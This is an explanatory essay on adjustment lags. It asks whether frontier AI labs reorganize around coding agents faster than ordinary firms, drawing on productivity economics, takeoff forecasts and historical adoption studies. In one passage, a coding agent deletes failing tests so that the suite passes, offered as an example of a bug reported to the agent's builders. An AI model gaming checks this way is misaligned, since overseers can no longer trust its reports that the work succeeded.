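# Whether frontier AI labs adjust to new tools faster than ordinary firms

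## What an adjustment lag is

An adjustment lag is the time between an organization gaining access to a tool and getting most of the benefit the tool can give. Organizations seldom get the full benefit of a better tool at once, because people have to learn to use it and the organization usually has to change how it divides, checks and plans work. Economists have studied such lags for electricity and computers. These lags now also matter for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because those companies use their own systems to do research.

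An adjustment lag is the time between when a company gets a new tool and when it produces more than it did before. Suppose a company that trains advanced AI models and a company that sells payroll software each have 200 programmers, and both give all of them the same coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input) on the same Monday. By Friday the programmers may be writing twice as much code, but if the same few senior people still have to read every change, the extra code waits for review and neither company has finished anything sooner. The question is whether the AI company gets past that stage faster than the payroll company, and why it would.

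### Four dates

The lag is easier to discuss when split into four dates.

| Date | What has happened | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Staff have the tool and permission to use it | Licences, logins |
| Regular use | Most people who could use the tool do so for a real share of their work | Surveys, usage logs |
| Reorganized work | The company has changed roles, review, planning and infrastructure to suit the tool | New review rules, new job descriptions, automated tests |
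| Higher output | The company finishes more, or better, of what it exists to make | Products shipped; for an AI company, how fast its models improve |

These dates can be years apart, and some may never come. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, coined the term "assimilation gap" for the difference between the number of firms that have acquired a technology and the number that have put it to use. They measured the gap for relational databases, high-level "fourth generation" programming languages and CASE tools, which automate parts of software design and coding. All three showed a gap. It was by far the largest for CASE, which would have seemed to be spreading quickly to anyone tracking only sales. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, cites a study that found that a year after introduction, 70 percent of CASE tools and techniques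 were never used and only 5 percent were widely used.

Claims that AI is spreading fast usually concern access and regular use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which reports nationally representative US surveys, is a careful example. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 10 percent had used it every workday. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI has spread at work faster than the personal computer did. These figures count how many people use the tool, so the 27 percent includes someone who opens a chatbot once a week. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a figure of 40 percent of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that it takes up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

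Data on firms show a similar difference between any use and deep use. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories and found that 22.8 percent used some AI in 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defined AI more narrowly and found that 13 percent of plants used it. Intensity, which accounts for how much of the work the AI covers, was 2.3 percent.

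The date when output rises is harder to find in data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that deep adoption rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025, with no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee. That result is equally consistent with a lag that hasn't ended and with a technology that adds little to revenue, and the study makes no causal claim.

### Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

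Once people use a tool regularly, most of the work needed to raise output is complementary investment, the time and money an organization spends on training, new processes, rewritten software and other things that make the tool productive. Some of this is co-invention, which means that users must invent ways to fit the technology to their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of developers in one enterprise, notes that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganized workflows, developed new skills and decentralized decisions. The electric motor is the classic example of slow adjustment. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), many factories first installed motors in layouts designed for steam, and the larger gains came only after firms redesigned production.

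Complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to become "data-driven". The company moves staff from producing goods for sale to building an online ordering system and teaching customers to use it. The accounts include these workers' wages in full but do not count the better process or the trained customers as output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Some years later, the new process helps the company sell more. The extra sales count as output, but the process behind them does not count as an input, so productivity looks higher than it is. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

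For productivity growth, the size of the error for one kind of capital is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here, I is the visible investment in the new technology, z is its price and Y is the firm's output, so zI/Y is the share of output that goes into visible investment. The symbol λ is the value of a unit of the technology once the firm has installed it and built training and processes around it. The first bracket is therefore the hidden value per visible dollar, which includes the cost of disruption during installation. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

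Suppose each visible dollar of investment comes with two hidden ones, and visible investment is 5 percent of output. If investment grows by 40 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 3 percentage points. When investment later stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 10 percent, measured growth is too high by 1 point. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even if hidden investment continues.

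Hidden investment does not appear in firms' accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. They compare firms' market values with their recorded assets and find, for example, that each dollar of accumulated research and development is associated with roughly 1.9 to 3 dollars of market value. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that, after adjusting for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. The method depends on investors pricing firms correctly. If a technology company's shares are expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, some of that 15.9 percent does not reflect hidden investment.

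A firm's measured productivity can thus dip while the firm is, properly counted, as productive as ever. In a real fall, effort goes into errors, waiting and broken routines, and produces nothing of lasting value. McElheran and colleagues argue that productivity really fell at American factories when they adopted AI for production. Plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the labor and capital used. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI on plants whose use of it depended on having in-house expertise, gave a loss of about 44 percent. The researchers warn against applying that figure to digitally advanced firms.

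Sharper evidence comes from inside the plants, where stocks of half-finished goods grew, which suggests that work was getting stuck between steps. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well. A plant that abandons such practices is losing know-how, and counting unmeasured investment would not turn that loss into a gain. The survey predates generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence about coding agents. The draft is also preliminary, and the data lack the exact year each plant adopted AI, so they cannot show when gains overtook losses.

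Both effects matter for working out when a lag ended. Hidden investment makes a company's figures improve later than its actual performance, while a real fall delays the actual improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a team finishes 100 units of work a month. It gets a new tool and starts reorganizing at once. While it reorganizes, it finishes only 80 units a month, because people are learning, writing tests and settling who approves what. Afterwards it finishes 130 a month.

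If the reorganization takes six months, the team falls 120 units behind where it would have been without the tool. It then gains 30 units a month, so it makes up the loss by month 10. If the reorganization takes twenty-four months, the shortfall is 480 units, and the team doesn't make it up until month 40.

| Total units finished by | No new tool | Six months of reorganizing | Twenty-four months of reorganizing |
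| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 6 | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Month 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Month 24 | 2,400 | 2,820 | 1,920 |
| Month 40 | 4,000 | 4,900 | 4,000 |

At month 6 the two teams have produced the same amount. By month 24 the faster team is 900 units ahead, which is nine months of work at the old pace, and the slower team never catches up. The adjustment lag is six months for the faster team and twenty-four for the slower one. Each team breaks even later, on a date that also depends on the size of the dip and the gain. The break-even month equals the months of reorganizing times a multiplier, (1 + monthly loss ÷ monthly gain), which is 1⅔ here. If the tool had raised the team's output only to 110, the multiplier would be 3, and the two teams would break even in months 18 and 72.

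The example counts finished units, so the team delivers less when output drops to 80. Whether it has also become less productive depends on how it used the effort that would have produced the other 20. If that effort went into tests and procedures worth 20 units, productivity is unchanged once they are counted, but if it was lost to confusion, productivity has fallen by a fifth.

Software teams have had very poor information for this calculation. Kemerer collected the predictions given to buyers of CASE tools around 1990. One consultancy's model predicted that productivity would return to its old level in about six months, and another's predicted more than a year. For a mixture of tools from several vendors, the estimate was over two years. A trade publication advised managers to plan on half the normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and an improvement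 of 30 to 50 percent after that. On those figures, a team breaks even between month 18 and month 22. No published data supported any of these curves, and Kemerer thought some of the disagreement might come from plotting them against months, when people learn from one project to the next. He also described how managers who expect output to hold steady and then rise may give up the tool when output falls, before its gains have made up for the loss. Later surveys of DevOps, a set of practices that give developers and operations staff joint responsibility for writing and running software, found a similar dip.

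### Why the length matters for AI research

In most industries a long adjustment lag postpones gains, but in AI research it may also delay the next tool, because AI systems are themselves used to build new ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. The paper identifies two things that could dampen this loop, shortages of computing power and "integration frictions", the difficulties of fitting AI into real work. Much of this friction is part of the adjustment lag, which determines how soon a better model helps build its successor.

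The harm from a lag depends on whether a company has to go through it again for every model. Suppose the team in the worked example gets a new model every twelve months, and each one requires a new six-month reorganization. The team then spends half of each year at 80 and half at 130, an average of 105, which is hardly better than having no tool. With a twenty-four-month reorganization, it would never leave 80. These figures assume the worst case, in which none of the work carries over to the next model. A good deal of it should carry over, since a set of automated tests, or a rule about which changes an agent may make alone, can also be used with the next model. If nearly all of it carries over, the company goes through the long reorganization once, and later models help soon after they arrive.

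Outsiders can rarely see which of these is happening. As evidence that adoption of AI coding products is widespread, Chan and colleagues cite two figures on use: 47 percent of developers use AI tools daily, and AI generates half of the new code at Google. Some of the measures the paper asks companies to start tracking would help identify the later dates: how researchers divide their hours, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of performance.

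### Which firms the comparison concerns

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. A software-native firm is one whose main product is software and whose core staff write it. Frontier labs are one kind. An ordinary firm is any firm that is not a frontier lab, so the payroll company, a bank and a steelmaker all count.

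One company can contain both a frontier lab and an ordinary firm. Google DeepMind is a frontier lab, while most of Google is an ordinary software-native firm, so a figure for code across all of Google describes the lab only loosely. A frontier lab that adjusts faster than a steelmaker may only be adjusting as fast as any software company would, so labs are better compared with other software-native firms, preferably of similar age. McElheran and colleagues found that older plants accounted for much of the productivity loss from AI and that younger ones fared better. A young lab could therefore adjust faster than an old software company for reasons that have little to do with building AI.

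## The case that frontier labs adjust quickly

Tom Davidson makes the most explicit argument that labs will have short adjustment lags. He developed it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. His subject is "takeoff", the period between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work, weighted by pay, and AI that could do all of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he distinguishes what AI can do from what people use it for. For the economy as a whole, he guesses that the abilities will take about three years to arrive and deployment about ten, provided the AI does what people intend. He notes that new technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth and that workers will try to block systems that threaten their jobs.

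He expects hardly any such delay in AI research, with "impact takeoff within AI R&D to match capabilities takeoff fairly closely". He thinks that regulation will apply less strongly there and that labs have good reason to use AI in their own research. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, an interview from soon after GPT-4's release, he added that AI researchers understand their own tasks and workflow, so "there aren't going to be delays to rolling it out".

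Elsewhere he is less categorical. He gives takeoff a 40 percent chance of lasting more than five years, partly because he expects some lag before labs deploy AI in their research. He also says that restructuring work around partial automation typically takes decades, but he thinks firms may skip that step because AI will improve too fast for them to finish it. On this view, by the time AI takes over a fifth of someone's job, it will understand the whole workflow well enough to fit into it without the work being restructured. That may be right, but it would help ordinary firms, such as banks, as much as labs.

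The size of the lag matters a good deal to Davidson's forecast. He guesses that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 percent by about 1.8. If a lab's tools could do 40 percent of the tasks but the lab uses them for only 20 percent, its speedup would be about 1.3.

Forethought's later papers focus on what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that better AI could produce still better AI fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Their abstract names two further bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power needed for experiments, neither of which involves reorganizing a company. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion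 be?* simulates progress from the moment a lab deploys AI that can fully automate AI research. The simulation makes cognitive labor proportional to software quality, which assumes that better software adds labor with no lag.

If software quality doubles every D months and a lab needs L months to put each improvement to use, then at any moment the lab has only 2^(−L/D) of the labor that the simulation gives it. With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, that is half. If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months and the lag stays at six, it is a quarter. Assuming zero lag, as the simulation does, is defensible for AI that replaces every researcher, since few human routines would remain to rearrange, but much less so while people and AI systems share the work. In any case, the paper's introduction acknowledges that guesswork significantly influences the results.

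The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has become more cautious about that shared period. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group had previously forecast, in significant part because the group now expects smaller research speed-ups before that point. A speed-up depends on both how good the tools are and how well a lab uses them, so the forecast includes any lag but doesn't state its length.

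People at the labs mostly describe how much they use AI, or how close they are to automating research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. These statements don't show how quickly the labs adjust to new tools. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some outside observers see the early stages of a self-improvement loop in researchers' use of AI, while others see something more mundane.

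Davidson argues for short lags in a few sentences, and in the models they are mostly an assumption. A fuller case has to explain why a lab would reorganize faster than another company. Much of the relevant theory comes from older work on how firms adopt technology.

### Small size

A change in how a company works needs the agreement of the people it affects. Suppose a lab wants to let coding agents make small code changes without human review, and each person who must agree has a 90 percent chance of answering within a week. The chance that everyone answers within the week is 73 percent if three people must agree, but 12 percent if twenty must. A small company also has fewer systems that the new rule could break, so whoever makes the change can check a larger share of them beforehand.

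Some economists have thought that size helps firms adjust. Joseph Schumpeter suggested that large firms can take on more risk and that their large facilities make new methods easier to implement (Clement, *Creative Disruption*, 2008). In a small lab, the people who would redesign code review also run the experiments, so research slows while they do it. A large company can give the job to a separate team. Being small probably speeds up the decision to change more than it speeds up the work that follows. The advantage is also temporary, since the labs have been hiring quickly.

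### Technical staff

Fitting a new tool to a firm's own work takes further invention, called co-invention, and a frontier lab already employs people who can do much of it. Suppose a coding agent can write the code for an experiment but cannot start a run on the company's computers or read the results. A researcher at a lab can build the missing connection the same week, while a steelmaker would more likely ask a vendor and wait.

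Such skills matter even when a firm gets its technology from outside. Eric von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, cites Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm's ability to absorb outside technical knowledge depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. He also cites Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, which found that passing on and absorbing know-how that did not come with the machines and blueprints accounted for 19 percent of project costs on average and as much as 59 percent.

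Davidson also argues that high pay gives labs a strong incentive to automate their own research, since doubling the productivity of an engineer who earns $500,000 a year is worth far more than doubling that of someone in a typical industry. This argument is stronger for buying tools than for reorganizing around them. If the same expensive engineers have to do the reorganizing, the cost rises along with the benefit. High pay makes a change more worthwhile only when some of its costs do not rise with pay, such as the cost of the computing power that runs the agents.

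The larger difficulty is that every software-native firm also has programmers, who can build integrations and understand their own workflow as well as AI researchers understand theirs. Technical staff therefore give a lab no advantage over such firms.

### Building the tool and using it

Staff at a lab use tools that their own colleagues are still developing. Von Hippel's work on "sticky" information explains why this might matter. He defines the stickiness of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer a unit of it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Some information is sticky because nobody has put it into words. For example, most swimmers don't know that they stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely. Other information is sticky because there is so much of it, and nobody can tell in advance which part will matter. A scientist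 discussing copies of a gravity-wave detector imagined a technician who always weighed down the glued parts with a copy of a physics journal. Anyone building a second detector might need to know that, but the first team might never think to mention it.

A new product usually needs sticky information from both the user, who knows what the work requires, and the manufacturer, who knows what the technology can do. Work on a problem therefore tends to move back and forth between them. Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards, where the plant and the machines' developers were two to three hours apart by car. The work shifted between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. The developers learned which facts were relevant only by working on the problem, so they could not have asked the plant for them at the start.

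At a lab, the people who use a tool and the people who build it can work in the same office. Suppose a coding agent keeps deleting failing tests so that the test suite passes. If an outside customer reports this, the vendor has to try to reproduce the problem without access to the customer's code. A lab researcher can show the whole run to a colleague who works on the agent, and the colleague can try a fix on the same code that afternoon. This closeness is the one condition that separates labs from other software companies, and it should help most with a lab's own tools.

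The colleague can quickly change the agent's instructions or the software around the model, but a fault in the model itself may have to wait for more training. People can also take a long time to learn to use something well, even when the information they need is readily available. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance cost fell to 30 percent of its initial level after a decade of use because its users got better at maintaining it.

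Vendors can also narrow the labs' advantage. Von Hippel reasons that when the same kind of information has to move often, it is worth making it less sticky, for example by giving users tools to solve their own problems. A coding agent that customers can adapt to their own rules and systems is one such tool. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay "AI as Normal Technology", describes an obstacle that many customers still face. Much of what an organization knows about how it does things is unwritten, which makes it hard for an AI system to learn. Labs also have unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments are worth running, but the people who have it can work directly with the people who train the models.

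Early access is a separate advantage that does not shorten the lag. If a lab's staff get a model three months before customers do, and both then take a year to reorganize, the lab finishes three months earlier, though both have a one-year lag.

### Competition

If a company with no serious rival takes two years to reorganize, it gives up two years of gains. A lab in a close race may also lose customers, researchers and investors to whoever reorganized first. Davidson thinks a lab that expects to automate its own research may prioritize improving its models over selling them.

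Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes firms quicker to adopt new methods, and Clement traces the dispute. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist has less incentive to pay for a new method, because it restricts its output and so spreads the fixed cost over fewer units. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist will often adopt a new method just to keep it from a rival and protect its monopoly. Both arguments assumed that adoption goes smoothly. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) dropped that assumption. Firms often have to cut output temporarily when they adopt a technology, and the profit on the lost or delayed sales is part of the cost.

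A simplified version shows the effect. A firm earns a margin m on each unit it sells. If it switches methods it sells nothing for d months, and afterwards it saves s on each unit for h months. With steady monthly sales, switching pays if

s × h > m × d

Suppose the disruption lasts 6 months and the new method then saves $2 a unit for 36 months. The firm gains $72 for each unit of monthly sales. A competitive firm with a margin of $1 loses $6 during the disruption and should switch, while a monopolist with a margin of $20 loses $120 and should keep the old method. In the full model, more market power means less innovation if the disruption is large enough, but Gilbert and Newbery's result still holds if it is small.

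Disruptions can be large. Clement describes how Boeing asked its suppliers to preassemble big sections of the 787. The suppliers fell behind schedule, and deliveries slipped while Boeing had orders for 817 planes, worth more than $100 billion.

The model supports the case for fast adjustment only if a lab resembles the competitive firm, which switches readily because it earns little on the sales it gives up. A lab in a close race may earn little on its current output but still lose a lot by giving up sales, because customers who leave for a better model may not come back. The margin m should then include the value of keeping up with rivals, which could be very large in a close race.

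The team in the earlier example drops from 100 units a month to 80 for six months, then produces 130. By month 8 it has finished 740 units, against 800 for a rival that kept its old methods. It passes the rival after month 10, and by month 12 it has finished 1,260 units to the rival's 1,200. The team should therefore already have started reorganizing if the competition will last well past month 10, but should wait if a big contract or funding round depends on who leads in month 8.

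A race between labs shortens the lag in adjusting to a new tool when reorganizing reduces output only slightly at first and labs expect the race to last longer than it takes to make up the loss. When every release looks decisive, a lab has a reason to hand out the tool but put off reorganizing until after the launch, and by then the next launch is approaching. Converting one team at a time would keep total output steadier but lengthen the lag.

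### Young firms and helpful agents

Young companies have fewer habits to unlearn and less old software to rewrite, and McElheran and colleagues found that younger factories fared better with AI. But most labs set up their review rules and research software before coding agents could do much, so even a young lab has old practices to change. Google DeepMind is also part of a much older company. And this advantage isn't specific to AI labs, since a young payroll company would have it too.

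Coding agents could do some of the reorganizing themselves. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at some tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers fairly difficult tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Moving a company's tests to a new system could be such a task, because an engineer can run the old and new versions and compare the results. Deciding which changes an agent may make without approval is harder to check, because a company may not find out for months whether it decided well.

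How much this helps depends on how much of the reorganization is software work. Suppose it would take twelve months, one step after another, and agents make the software part ten times faster. The total falls to about five and a half months if software is 60 percent of the work, but only to almost nine if it is 30 percent. Other firms can buy similar agents to shorten their own lags, though probably by less at a bank than at a company whose programmers already control its main systems.

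### What the case predicts

Davidson's version holds only if labs adjust to new tools within months. If AI went from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in three years, a lab that took two years to benefit from each new tool would spend most of that time using methods suited to much weaker systems. AI's impact on research would then lag well behind its abilities.

The individual mechanisms make predictions as well.

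| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small size | A lab's lag gets longer as it grows | Large labs reorganize as fast as small ones |
| Technical staff | Software-native firms of all kinds adjust quickly | Firms full of programmers still take years |
| Building the tool | A lab adjusts faster to its own agent than to a rival's | The two take equally long |
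| Competition | Labs accept a short dip and reorganize early | Labs under pressure keep postponing changes to review and planning |
| Youth | Young firms adjust faster than old ones of similar size | Age makes no difference |
| Help from agents | Each better model shortens the next reorganization | Reorganizing takes as long as before |

If a payroll company of the same age and size adjusts as quickly as a lab, building AI is not what makes the lab fast. High uptake alone would not be enough to support the case, because researchers could start using agents within weeks and the extra code could still pile up in review. The case would be much weaker if nearly everyone at a lab had used agents for a year or two, but the same queues remained and its models were improving no faster than before. The queues would be stronger evidence than the models' rate of improvement, because a shortage of computing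 power could also hold back the models.

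## The case that software companies adjust slowly too

AI researchers may learn a coding agent within days and connect it to their own systems within a week, but their labs could still adjust slowly. Technical skill helps people learn a tool faster. It helps much less in deciding who may approve an agent's changes, how many experiments a team should plan once code takes little effort to write, or which manager gives up a veto. Software companies face these questions too, and they took years to adjust to cloud computing (renting computers instead of running one's own) and continuous delivery (keeping software always ready to release). There is unusually good data on who was slow to adjust to an earlier change in the computer rooms of large American organizations.

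### From mainframes to client/server

In the 1980s most large organizations ran their payroll, accounts and reservations on mainframes, which are large central computers. They were powerful but hard to use and change. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople accounted for a drop in sales in the West had to ask a specialist and wait. Client/server computing divided the work between desktop computers (clients) and shared machines that kept the data (servers). In the late 1980s technologists expected organizations to switch fairly quickly.

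Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 percent of all large-scale computer users in the United States. They recorded when each site first added servers and when it removed its last mainframe. By the end of 1994, about 7,500 sites (60 percent) had added servers, on the broader of two definitions of a server, and about 1,860 (15 percent) had removed their last mainframe. The 15 percent figure makes the sites look slower than they were, because mainframes still did some jobs better, and a site that kept one may already have had most of the benefit of switching. About 2,500 sites dropped out of the data during the study.

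The researchers attribute the delay to co-invention, meaning that users had to find a purpose for what the new system could produce, which required changing jobs and reporting lines. A bank that moves its customer accounts to a client/server system, for example, has to decide things that no vendor can decide for it, such as which clerks may correct a balance, what a branch manager sees, and who deals with it when the nightly totals disagree.

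Co-invention also tends to be slower than invention. Engineers build on shared science, and a vendor can sell one design millions of times, but each organization has to work out most of its own procedures. Bresnahan told Stanford News in 1996 that he expected finding the best uses of computers to take even longer than it had for electric motors, because office work varies more than factory work. Frontier labs resemble one another more than most offices do, so a lab might save time by copying how a rival reviews agents' code, if it can find out what the rival does.

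### Which sites moved late

One popular theory predicted that the sites with the most complicated systems would move off mainframes first, because they were the unhappiest with them and had the most to gain. The co-invention theory predicted that these sites would move last. To test the two theories, Bresnahan and Greenstein took the software that each site listed as important in 1989 and looked at how much was for scientific calculation, how much was for complex databases and communications, and how much the site had written itself.

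The more closely a site's computing was tied to how the organization worked, the later the site tended to start. Scientific sites started first. The slowest starters had written many of their own programs with complex database and communications tools, and their expected wait was over 25 percent longer than that of a scientific site. That difference is real, but much smaller than the difference between weeks and years.

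Some of the late movers were very sophisticated users of computers. They included companies with systems that updated records while a customer waited, such as reservation systems and cash machine networks, which had been the most adventurous commercial use of large computers in the 1980s. Banks and insurers started and finished late, as did business services, a broad category in which the researchers single out online services and system integrators (companies that build computer systems for others). System integrators had plenty of technical staff, which suggests that technical staff alone are not enough to make an organization adjust quickly.

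However, computer makers, chemical companies and other businesses with many engineers started and finished early. Technical people were among both the early and late adopters, so the study is evidence against a general rule that technical organizations adjust quickly, but it doesn't show that they are slow. Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute the difference between the two groups to how many other people's jobs depended on the system.

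A frontier lab does both kinds of work. A researcher running a small experiment alone is much like the early scientific users, who often had junior scientists look after their computers and resisted central control. When hundreds of people share the same training code, computing power and release date, a change in how they work affects all of them, and the lab is more like an airline with a reservation system. The same lab could therefore adjust quickly in its small experiments and slowly in its largest projects.

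Another finding is more encouraging for labs, which write much of their own research software. Among complex sites, those with more in-house software tended to start switching later but not to finish later. Bresnahan and Greenstein suggest that computing departments may have been protecting their own position, or may have needed time to learn how to rewrite unusual programs. They weakly prefer the second explanation, because resistance should have delayed the finish too.

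The study also weakens the argument that labs will move fast because they have much to gain. Bresnahan and Greenstein expected industries to differ in both the costs and the benefits of switching, and were surprised that costs seemed to explain most of the extreme cases. The sites with the most to gain in the long run were the slowest to switch. But the study has no separate measure of competition, and few of these sites faced competition like that between AI labs.

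To reduce the risk of switching, some sites ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, which could mean paying twice for computers and software costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A lab that lets agents review code will probably have people check the same changes for a while, and it will save little during that time. It is unclear whether such overlaps got shorter with practice. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude from their statistical model that switching became easier, but in their raw counts the share of hard switches, where a site added servers a year before it cut mainframe capacity, rose from about a quarter in 1988–90 to half in 1992–94.

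Two economists published comments with the paper. Ken Flamm pointed out that it has no direct data on adjustment costs, so it can't establish that they made the slow industries slow. He also thought that small computers had been replacing mainframes throughout the 1980s and that the study covered only the central computer rooms, where resistance was strongest. David Brownstone found the evidence compelling but noted that firms had good reason to wait if they expected better tools. A lab may also be sensible to put off reorganizing if next year's agents will be able to do more of the work, though it still adjusts just as slowly.

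### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that AI will follow this kind of pattern is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may change the economy profoundly but gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their central claim that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from those effects.

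The chain has four steps, and something different limits the speed of each. The examples come from Narayanan's slides.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Herding, when researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, and the "last mile" between a demonstration and a usable product |
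| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizational change, laws and norms |

The distinction between the last two steps matters most for labs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas changes that need many people to act together are much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernizing it are now obvious. Controllers are highly skilled, but none of them can replace the system alone.

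Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Better benchmark scores at a lab therefore can't settle whether they are right.

Their argument about AI research itself is different. They doubt that AI systems that improve AI will lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are outside the systems themselves, and better design can't remove them. They also think that researchers are nowhere near creating a loop in which AI keeps improving AI, and that the AI community may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. A lab could run into these limits on research however well it reorganized, so the essay is weaker evidence that labs adjust slowly than it first appears.

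Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to achieve recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. A 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, makes many of the same points with another year of evidence, as its author acknowledges. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

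The two sides disagree less about the next few years. In late 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the three writers behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, other parts will become bottlenecks, so research will speed up but not dramatically. The three "AI 2027" writers' median dates for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035.

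This is a useful concession from people who expect very fast progress, but it concerns the size of the gain, not how long a lab takes to get it. A lab can reorganize to fix the bottleneck if it is code review, but reorganizing will help only a little if it is a shortage of computing power.

### A moderate version

In a moderate version of the slow case, early adoption and adaptation happen at different speeds within a single lab, which takes up new tools in weeks but needs years to redesign review, planning and decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027" can end up inconsistent. This version avoids that problem because it involves no claim about superintelligence.

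Suppose one round of research takes ten working days. Researchers spend three days writing code, three waiting for review and two deciding what to run next, and the experiment takes two. Within weeks, a coding agent cuts the time spent writing code to half a day, so a round takes seven and a half days. If the lab later redesigns review and decisions so that each takes one day, a round takes four and a half. The agent accounts for less than half of the five and a half days saved, and the lab gets the rest only when it finishes the redesign.

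The result depends heavily on how much of the ten days goes to writing code. If researchers had spent six days on it, the lab would have gotten most of the benefit from the agent alone, and the adjustment lag would have lasted only weeks. The moderate version is right only if review, planning and decisions take up a large part of the work and a lab can shorten them.

On this view, the redesign would take years partly because organizations get few chances to learn. A team that sets its priorities every quarter and needs six attempts to find a good way of planning around agents will take eighteen months, however good its programmers are. Mistakes in review rules can also take months to show. Changing who makes decisions takes authority away from some people, who may dispute whether the agents are ready.

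Labs can shorten this by having several teams try different rules at the same time, and by testing an agent's reviews on old changes whose faults they already know. But a rule that works for one team may fail when several teams share the same code, so labs still have to try it at full scale.

### Where the two cases part

The cases for fast and slow adjustment disagree, or need different evidence, on five points:

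1. Whether the precedents apply. A server could not help rewrite a company's procedures, but a coding agent can do some of that work. If it can do most of it, the record of cloud computing and DevOps is a poor guide.
2. How fast people take up the tools. Slow uptake at labs would count against both the fast case and the moderate version. Fast uptake fits both, so it can't decide between them.
3. What holds the tools back inside the labs. Programmers can fix a missing connection themselves, but rules about security and approval need agreement from other people.
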